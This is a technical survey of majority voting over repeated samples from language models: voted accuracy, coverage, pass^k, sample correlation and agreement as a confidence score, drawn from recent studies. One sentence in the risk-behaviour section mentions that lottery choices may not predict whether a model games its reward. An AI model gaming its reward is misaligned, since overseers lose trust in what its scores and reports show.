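| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% |

On a separate test of 77 questions from April 2025, the six larger models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97% of questions, and voting did not significantly improve any of them. The two small models gained 3.9 and 4.9 points on the larger set, with many answers changing for better or worse. For the 7B model, voting corrected 98 wrong first answers and replaced 58 right ones with wrong ones.

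Voting corrected 18 of the 28 wrong answers in GPT-5's first sample on the LSAT, and it didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. Ku concludes that frontier models' errors on the test are deterministic, so voting can't fix them, but this is only partly true of GPT-5. The first sample may have been an unlucky one, though, because GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate run with one answer per question, and the vote adds only 0.2 points to that score. Turning on GPT-5's thinking phase made more difference, adding 3.4 points to its single-answer accuracy.

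The gain in percentage points is a poor measure of how much voting helps a model that is already close to 100% accuracy, because few errors remain to correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on MATH-500, using eight samples. Voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. The reasoning models gained 1.1 points on average and the others 3.5, because the reasoning models had about a third as many errors to begin with.

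### Harder tests

On tests that leave more room for improvement, some strong models still gain a lot from voting. *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured single-sample accuracy, voted accuracy and coverage for models from late 2025, on tests including BeyondAIME (100 competition math problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 multiple-choice science questions).

| Model and test | Samples | Single-sample accuracy | Voted accuracy | Coverage |
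|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 16 | 59.4% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 16 | 70.1% | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BeyondAIME | 8 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 16 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 16 | 81.5% | 78.8% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 16 | 85.3% | 80.3% | 97.0% |

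Four open-weight models with single-sample accuracies between 65% and 77% on BeyondAIME gained 4 to 6 points from voting over eight samples. A weaker model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, went from 31% to 46% with 16 samples.

Individual figures are noisy because each vote yields only one answer per question. With voting, GPT-5 scored 67% on BeyondAIME with eight samples, which is below its single-sample accuracy, and 73% with 16. I read the table as evidence of a real gain on BeyondAIME for most models and no dependable gain on GPQA-Diamond. Other results on GPQA-Diamond are also mixed. The four open reasoning models Althoubi tested gained an average of 5.3 points there with eight samples, and 9.2 points on problems from AIME, a US math competition.

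*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to a contest with 50 olympiad-level problems. The model, gpt-oss-120b, solved about 69% of problems in a single attempt, which would give a score of 34 or 35. With eight attempts per problem and a vote that gave more weight to confident ones, the average score over 21 runs was 39.3. According to the contest's hosts, the model solved about 45.5 problems at least once in 20 attempts, so the vote captured less than half of the possible gain.

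Published results for 2026 frontier models mostly give coverage, not voted accuracy. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains the choice: on several of its tests a model takes a series of actions or produces structured output, and no single rule for counting votes fits them all. Coverage still shows how much there is to gain:

- In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), models tried 100 research-level math questions 20 times each. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of runs and solved 75 questions at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% and solved 44.
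- In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of scientific thinking, going from one attempt to five raised Claude Opus 4.7's coverage from 26.4% to 50.0% and GPT-5.5's from 21.7% to 36.4%.
- In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), on reasoning about and modifying laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit on average. Picking the best of ten attempts with the help of the answer key would raise that to about 75%.

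These are upper limits on what a vote could achieve. For GPT-5.5 on the Leipzig questions, the limit is a gain of 23 points. The limit for Claude Opus 4.7 is higher, at 29 points, but a vote would probably achieve a smaller share of it. On the questions it solved at least once, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 7 of 20 runs on average, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. It gave no answer in a third of all its runs.

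### When the gain is large

Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample is correct on a given question. Because a very large vote is right whenever the correct answer leads and wrong otherwise, its gain over a single sample is

$$\text{gain} = \text{average over questions of } \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the correct answer leads} \\ -p & \text{if a wrong answer leads} \end{cases}$$

Voting adds almost no accuracy on questions with $p$ near 0 or 1. It adds the most on questions where the model is often wrong but its wrong answers differ from one another. So voting should help most when single-sample accuracy is intermediate, and on questions whose answers can be any number rather than one of a few options.

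When all five samples agree, the vote returns the same answer as a single sample. GPT-5's five samples agreed on 92.8% of the LSAT questions, so voting could have raised its accuracy by at most 7.2 percentage points.

Voting picks a wrong answer when correct answers are too rare among the samples to win. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports that this often happens on HMMT, a hard student math competition.

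Single-sample accuracy is only a rough guide to how much voting helps, though. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested models on MathVista, a set of math questions about images. Voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 69.7% to 79.6%, but GPT-4o mini, which started at a similar level, improved only from 65.9% to 68.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 84.8%, lost half a percentage point.

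*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for several open models, and the gains are similarly uneven. With ten samples, four small models improved on greedy decoding by 4.8 points on average across three math tests. Mistral-7B, for example, gained 17.4 points on GSM8K but only 0.6 on MathQA. With four samples, three stronger reasoning models gained 7.3 points on average on AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

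### Voting or longer reasoning

The computation needed for voting grows in proportion to the number of samples, and it quickly becomes large with reasoning models. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B wrote about 16,000 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning turned on, so eight samples took about 128,000 tokens. Parascandolo and colleagues report that four samples from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus took an average of one hour per AIME question on a single high-end graphics processor.

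On limited hardware, samples that run at the same time must share computing power. Nitarach's contest allowed five hours on one processor. When a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, made 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, each attempt had less time. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and the score fell from 31 to 26.

The same tokens could instead pay for longer reasoning. Althoubi's data allow a direct comparison, because Qwen3 can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. These are the results on MATH-500, with token counts per problem:

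| Model | Reasoning | Samples | Approximate tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 8 | 9,600 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 1 | 5,300 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 8 | 7,000 | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 1 | 4,400 | 95.8% |

One answer with reasoning was more accurate than a vote over eight answers without reasoning, and it took less compute. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found something similar on tasks that require many steps in a row. When Gemma 3 12B used the same number of tokens for voting as for a chain of thought, voting helped only a little, and less than the chain of thought did.

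It is less clear what to do once a model already reasons at length. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used three small reasoning models and a budget of 16,000 tokens. Parallel samples gave about 22% more accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *ParaThinker* (2025), a single chain stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, while parallel chains kept improving. (ParaThinker merges its chains with a trained summarizing step, so this isn't purely a result about voting.)

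By contrast, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found in *The Sequential Edge* that chains that built on earlier attempts beat parallel voting at equal token budgets in 95.6% of the configurations they tried, using five open models and three tests.

These studies don't directly contradict each other, because revising an earlier attempt is different from being made to continue after finishing. The better method also varied by model in tests by Ahmadpour and colleagues. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when it criticized and revised its own answer (89.6%) than with voting (84.4%), while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better with voting (79.6%) than with revision (67.8%). However, the tests did not give both methods the same token budget.

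*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a simple model of the choice. Suppose that the chance of a wrong answer after thinking with budget $b$ is

$$\varepsilon(b) = 0.08 + 0.22\,e^{-b}$$

More thinking lowers the error rate of a single answer, but never below 8%. A single answer is wrong 16.1% of the time with a thinking budget of 1 and 9.1% of the time with a budget of 3. Three independent answers with a budget of 1 each use the same total budget, but their majority is wrong only 6.9% of the time. As the number of independent votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches zero.

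But samples tend to fail on the same questions, and voting can't remove those shared failures. In the model, voting beats longer reasoning at every number of samples shown if the correlation between failures is 0 or 0.2, but longer reasoning wins if it is 0.5 or 0.8. The larger the share of its errors a language model repeats across samples, the stronger the case for using the budget on longer reasoning.

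## What does agreement say about a model's reliability?

People use "reliability" to mean three things: giving the same answer consistently, giving a correct answer every time, and giving a correct answer after a vote. Agreement among samples shows only the first. A model that is right every time is reliable in all three senses, but a model can also give the same wrong answer consistently, or reach the correct answer by vote even though some of its samples are wrong.

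Two imaginary models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A has a 60% chance of being right on each question, while Model B is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.52 | 1 |
| Pass^8 | 0.017 | 0.60 |
| Coverage, 8 samples | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| Voted accuracy, 101 samples | 0.98 | 0.60 |

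A model can score well under majority voting and still be unreliable on a single run. A has much higher voted accuracy than B, but someone who asks A a question once gets a wrong answer 40% of the time, and A answers the same question correctly eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. B is more reliable than A only if reliability means agreement, because B gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

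Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about accuracy, which does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Voting can remove A's errors but not B's, though B's users can learn which questions to keep away from it because it always fails on the same ones. How much random failure is tolerable also depends on whether a person checks the work. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but not an acceptable replacement for that person.

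### Repeatability and validity

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, uses "reliability" only in the first of these senses. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its designers intended. Bathroom scales that always show three kilos too much are reliable but not valid. Agreement among samples is evidence of reliability in this sense, but how well it predicts correctness has to be tested separately.

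Psychometricians also distinguish test-retest reliability, where the same test gives the same result twice, from parallel-forms reliability, where different versions of a test give the same result. Drawing ten samples from one prompt checks only test-retest reliability. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues checked both in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), a study of how language models handle risk.

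In stability experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, a model chose between a gamble and a sure payment, both in play-money tokens. The gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faced each of the eleven amounts 50 times. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure payment is its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a cautious model switches well below 10. A model that gambles at 9 and takes the sure payment at 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

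For test-retest reliability, they measured the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stayed the same. For parallel-forms reliability, they changed details that should make no difference and measured how far the certainty equivalent moved. They swapped the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the eleven amounts either together or one at a time. They also wrote 37 reworded versions and 31 with an irrelevant sentence added. The table gives some of the results in tokens. Its rewording column leaves out the most variable fifth of the versions.

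| Model | Same prompt (standard deviation) | Reworded (largest difference) | Options swapped | Amounts together or separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models on both kinds of reliability. The paper's text calls it the most stable at one point, but these numbers measure spread, so higher means less stable. Its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the amounts appeared together.

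The other three models may be so steady because they calculate the gamble's average payout and compare it with the sure payment, a calculation that gives the same result however the question is worded. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, stability mostly improved from one generation to the next, and the full-size models became less cautious. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57, while GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

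Models can also give stable answers without calculating averages. Mikaelson and colleagues tried realistic scenarios in which a low payoff had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models chose cautiously in these scenarios, and changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale. The shift was 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios where nothing in the prompt settled whether to choose caution or the higher average. Stable answers therefore suggest that a model is applying one clear rule, but that rule may be wrong.

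The study also shows that a reliable measurement may not be valid for another purpose. When Mikaelson and colleagues changed the payoffs to dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral on a gamble worth $10 on average. On one worth $10 million, it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the average payout. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the discount grew from about 5% to about 15%. An investor who tested either model on small bets could get the same result every time and still be wrong about how that model would handle a large fund. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent, such as whether it games its reward.

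### Stable scores and stable answers

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, as shown by exam questions, which have an answer key, unlike attitudes to risk. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a set of rules for organizing software teams. Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts. All three scored above the real exam's pass mark of 85%, and their accuracy varied little between runs. Vilar and colleagues then read a selection of the wrong answers and found systematic causes. Some errors involved restrictive wording in the question, and others followed common industry usage where the official Scrum rules differ. Repeating the exam is a poor way to find such errors,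 because their causes remain from one run to the next.

However, the experiment provides limited evidence about repeatability because Vilar and colleagues measured the variation in each model's overall accuracy, which can stay steady even when individual answers change. If model A took a 993-question yes-or-no exam several times, its score would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, even though 48% of its answers would differ between any two runs. Over so many questions, changes from wrong to right nearly cancel out changes from right to wrong.

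*HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tests models on writing or checking input for particle physics software. Ten locally hosted models each ran five times on its 28 tasks. A model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Yet 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others. The other 231, or 82.5%, had the same outcome all five times. That figure includes tasks that a model failed every time, so it measures only repeatability.

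### Succeeding every time

Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ samples are correct, so a model scores well only if its answers are both repeatable and correct. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *FinancialAuditBench* by running eleven models eight times on each of 45 financial auditing tasks. Each task included the files of an invented company and a spreadsheet to complete. A spreadsheet passed only if it met all the applicable criteria, about ten on average.

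Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It passed 69% of single runs, but its chance of passing every run fell to 60% for two runs, 50% for four and 44% for eight. The table breaks down this result and six others by task.

| Model | Pass rate, single run | Pass^8 | Tasks passed 8 times | 1–7 times | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 14 | 23 | 8 |
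| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 8 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 6 | 28 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0 | 26 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | 8 | 12 | 25 |

Claude Opus 5.5's pass^8 is far above the 5% that its average pass rate alone would imply, because it never failed on 20 of the tasks.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same single-run pass rate, and each passed 26 of the 45 tasks at least once. But GLM-5.2 passed seven tasks every time, and Kimi K3 passed none that consistently. Kimi K3 is therefore more like model A in the earlier example, and GLM-5.2 is more like model B. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an even clearer case of model B, because it had the lowest pass rate of the eleven models but tied for third on pass^8.

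These rankings depend on the settings. Nearly all the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and at the highest effort GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 44% to 71%. With only 45 tasks, a difference of one or two tasks between models means little. A model that passes a task 90% of the time also has a 43% chance of passing all eight runs, so eight passes don't show that it will always pass.

Two pass^k scores may also measure different things. Huang and colleagues gave a model the same files and instructions each time. Yao and colleagues used a second language model to play the customer in their customer-service test. They set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the customer could phrase the same request differently in each trial. To get a high pass^8 on that test, an agent has to handle varied conversations as well as its own randomness, so the score partly measures parallel-forms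 reliability.

Other measures leave correctness out. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, Rabanser and colleagues define its outcome consistency on that task as

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

and average this over all tasks. The result is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. With very many runs, model A would score 0.04 and model B would score 1. With only five runs per task, A would average 0.23, because some tasks come out 5–0 or 4–1 by luck.

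Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two agent tests. Outcome consistency was low even though they set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and even the newest models didn't reliably improve on it in both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs more varied. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail consistently. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.81, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

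Rewording a task can also make agents less reliable. Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, and many models were less accurate on these than on the original wording, although most of them coped well when a tool returned an error or changed its data format.

### Why more samples can't replace more questions

Measuring agreement, pass^k or voted accuracy requires repeated samples on the same question. These samples are much less useful for estimating a model's general accuracy because the answers have too much in common, like those of ten members of one household in an opinion poll.

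Suppose a test consists of questions drawn at random from a larger set, and a model answers each question $n$ times. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and let $s$ be the average of $p$ over the larger set. The measured accuracy is uncertain because both the choice of questions and the model's answers are random.

1. The test may happen to contain easy or hard questions. This contributes $\text{Var}(p)$, the variance of $p$ between questions, however many samples the model gives.
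2. The model may be lucky or unlucky on a particular question. This contributes the average of $p(1-p)$, divided by $n$.
3. With one sample per question, the two contributions add up to $s(1-s)$. Let $\rho$ be the share of this total that comes from differences between questions, so that $\rho = \text{Var}(p)/[s(1-s)]$.
4. With $n$ samples, the variance of the score on one randomly drawn question is then

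$$s(1-s)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right] = \frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If each of the $n$ samples answered a different question, the variance of their average would be $s(1-s)/n$. The extra factor, $1+(n-1)\rho$, is what survey statisticians call the design effect. So $n$ samples on one question are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

samples on separate questions, and this number can never exceed $1/\rho$. For model A, $\rho$ is 0 and every sample counts in full. For model B, $\rho$ is 1 and a thousand samples on a question are worth no more than one.

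Bay and Yearick estimated $\rho$ for two Llama models on two sets of math problems and got values between 0.41 and 0.61. At those values, 10,000 samples on one problem are worth about two. The samples on a given problem are still almost independent, and $\rho$ is high here mainly because some problems are much harder for the model than others.

The figures below assume 60% accuracy and a $\rho$ of 0.5. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the measured accuracy.

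| Questions | Samples per question | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

One answer to each of a thousand questions gives a much better estimate of a model's average accuracy than a thousand answers to each of a hundred questions. For this estimate, Bay and Yearick recommend sampling about two answers per problem and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

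That advice assumes the questions represent a wider field. If an evaluator cares only about the model's accuracy on these particular 100 questions, the first kind of luck no longer matters. Ten samples per question then reduce the standard error to 1.1 points, and more samples reduce it further.

The same $\rho$ also explains why some pass^k scores hold up better than others. Pass^2 is the average of $p^2$, which equals $s^2 + \text{Var}(p)$, so

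$$\rho = \frac{\text{pass\^{}}2 - s^2}{s(1-s)}$$

Huang and colleagues' results give a $\rho$ of about 0.4 for Kimi K3, 0.6 for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When $\rho$ is high, a model tends to repeat its successes and its failures, so pass^k is higher for a given accuracy and a second run adds less information to the first.

### How to label a voted score

A voted score depends on both the model and the voting procedure, so a chart that omits the procedure can mislead. In the *HeavySkill* results on BeyondAIME, Claude 4.5 Thinking scored 70.0% with a vote over 16 samples, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 70.1% with a single sample. A chart of those two scores would show a tie, but GPT-5 Thinking was almost 11 points ahead with one sample each and 3 points ahead with a vote over 16 samples each.

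A fair comparison uses the same number of samples for every model and reports that number. It should also give the single-sample accuracy, because most people ask a question only once. If the vote weights some samples more than others, or has a special rule for ties or missing answers, the comparison should include that too.

The labels pass@8 and pass^8 differ by one character and are easy to confuse, but on the auditing tasks Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.87 on the first and 0.44 on the second. A score "over 8 runs" could be either of these, the accuracy of a majority vote, or the average of eight single-run scores, which is 0.69. Averaging makes the estimate of single-run accuracy more precise, whereas voting changes which answers count as the model's output.

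The number of questions also matters. On a competition with 30 problems, a voted score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points as an estimate of accuracy on similar problems. This error is nearly the same whether each vote uses 64 samples or 1,000.

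## How well does agreement predict a correct answer?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the model was more often right on questions where more of its samples agreed. They suggested that low agreement could also be used as a sign that the model is uncertain. Developers have since used the agreement rate as a confidence score to decide which answers to accept or withhold and which questions to pass to a stronger model.

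Low agreement guarantees that a single sample will often be wrong. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 40%, the correct answer can't have more than that, so a single sample is wrong at least 60% of the time. A vote over many samples may still be right if the wrong answers are scattered. But high agreement doesn't guarantee that a single sample is likely to be right. If the most likely answer has a probability of 95%, a single sample is right either 95% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and only experiments can show how often each case occurs.

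### Testing a confidence score

Suppose a model answers eight questions ten times each, and someone checks the majority answers against a key. The results are invented.

| Question | Agreement rate | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Right |
| B | 1.0 | Wrong |
| C | 0.9 | Right |
| D | 0.9 | Right |
| E | 0.7 | Right |
| F | 0.6 | Wrong |
| G | 0.5 | Right |
| H | 0.4 | Wrong |

Two common tests look only at the order of the scores. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks move together, from −1 to 1. For these questions it is 0.23. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The five right answers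 and three wrong ones form 15 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in nine pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 9.5/15, or 0.63.

Some studies report only one of these numbers, but a conversion is possible. If $p$ is the share of right answers and few scores tie, the rank correlation is approximately

$$(2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

On a large test without ties, the rank correlation therefore can't exceed 0.87 even if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

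Calibration tests measure how well agreement works as the probability that an answer is right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy across groups of questions with similar scores, weighted by group size. In the example, the four questions with agreement of at least 0.9 have an average score of 0.95, but only 75% of the answers are right, a gap of 0.20. The other four have an average score of 0.55 and 50% are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.125. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Here it is 0.235, and more than half of that comes from question B. Ignoring agreement and giving every question a score of 0.625, the model's overall accuracy, would do just as well, with a Brier score of 0.234.

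A score can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Halving every agreement rate would change the calibration error but not the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If 62.5% of the answers are correct, giving every question a score of 0.625 would reduce the calibration error to zero and the AUROC to 0.5.

The last and most practical test is to have the system answer only the questions with the highest agreement. If it answers only A and B, half of its answers are wrong. The error rate is 25% for the top four questions, 20% for the top five, and 37.5% for all eight. The strictest cutoff has the highest error rate because the model is unanimously wrong on question B. Researchers plot these figures as a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of questions answered, not pass@k.

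### Agreement, entropy and the gap between the top two answers

The agreement rate doesn't depend on how the remaining votes are split among the other answers. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two scores that take this split into account. Let $p_1$ be the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, $p_2$ the share for the runner-up, and so on for all $m$ distinct answers.

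$$\text{agreement} = p_1 \qquad \text{gap} = p_1 - p_2 \qquad \text{entropy score} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln m}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the votes spread over the answers, so a high entropy score means that they are concentrated on a few. With 100 samples, the scores can differ like this:

| Votes | Agreement | Entropy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
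| 50, then ten answers with 5 each | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The agreement rate can't distinguish these two cases, and the other two scores rank them in opposite orders of confidence. The entropy score is higher for the first, where nearly all the votes go to two answers, while the gap is much larger for the second, where no other answer comes close to the leading one. The gap also estimates the lead that determines how many samples a vote needs, so it is the better guide to whether the same answer would win again.

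Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine sets of reasoning questions, with 40 samples per question. The table gives Brier scores for four of the models, and its last column shows the best alternative they tried for each. For Codex, this was the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it was a confidence stated in words, and for LLaMA-70B, it was the probability of the generated text.

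| Model | Agreement | Entropy score | Gap | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |

The choice among agreement, entropy and the gap usually mattered less than using one of them instead of an alternative. Agreement did best for Codex and most of the open models, while entropy and the gap did slightly better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the difference, but they could test this directly on only one pair of models. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5, three to five samples gave a much better confidence estimate than one, and the improvement leveled off after 15 to 20.

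Further training made agreement a worse predictor of correctness in some models. For Olmo-7B, the Brier score of the agreement rate worsened from 0.202 to 0.239 after instruction tuning, and to 0.268 after training on human preferences.

### GPT-4.1 on difficult questions

The largest test of agreement as a confidence score is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analyzed the work of 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant ran 25 questions from GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, and 25 from the AIME math competition under two conditions. They drew 50 samples per question in each condition at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. One group compared GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-4.1 mini, another compared mini with the full GPT-4.1, and a third compared mini with and without a chain of thought. Participants' questions overlapped,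 so Ding could check whether an error recurred with a different person and prompt.

Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The table shows some of the GPQA results. GPT-4.1 mini without a chain of thought has two rows because different participants ran it in each comparison.

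| Model | Average agreement | Voted accuracy | Rank correlation | Share with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (compared with GPT-4.1) | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (compared with chain of thought) | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |

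GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement among its sampled answers, but it was no more accurate than mini. Its agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Without a cutoff, 52% of all its answers were wrong, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have withheld almost a quarter of them and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. Its expected calibration error was 0.41, which equals its average agreement minus its accuracy. Subtracting 0.41 from every agreement score would make the average match the accuracy but wouldn't improve how the scores rank the answers.

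Ding's description of all the correlations as weak seems too harsh for AIME. Only about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's AIME answers were right, and at that accuracy its correlation of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.86. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more than on a test with four options.

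Writing out a chain of thought raised GPT-4.1 mini's single-sample accuracy by about 7 points on both GPQA and AIME. It is less clear that it made the score better at predicting which answers were correct. The score's rank correlation with correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and hardly changed on AIME.

Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding took 48 questions, put the four options into two new orders and drew 50 samples for each order. Mini's voted accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, close to random guessing, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini's majority vote chose the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models avoided option D regardless of where the correct answer was. With so few questions, the drop in accuracy could be partly chance, but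 the changes in the voted answers are harder to explain that way. A model biased towards a position can give the same letter in all 50 samples, even if it would choose different content when the options are reordered.

Ding also simulated a router that keeps a cheap model's answer when agreement is high and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 34% for passing questions on at random and 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini every time. (Ding labels these figures as GPQA results, but they look like averages over both tests, since mini scored over 50% on GPQA alone.) The router did badly because it sent the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which cost more and was less accurate than mini.

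The study has several weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, at equal accuracy, but the differences in calibration and rank correlation were too small to be conclusive. Some GPQA questions also appear to have ambiguous or wrong official answers, which makes confident errors look more common than they are.

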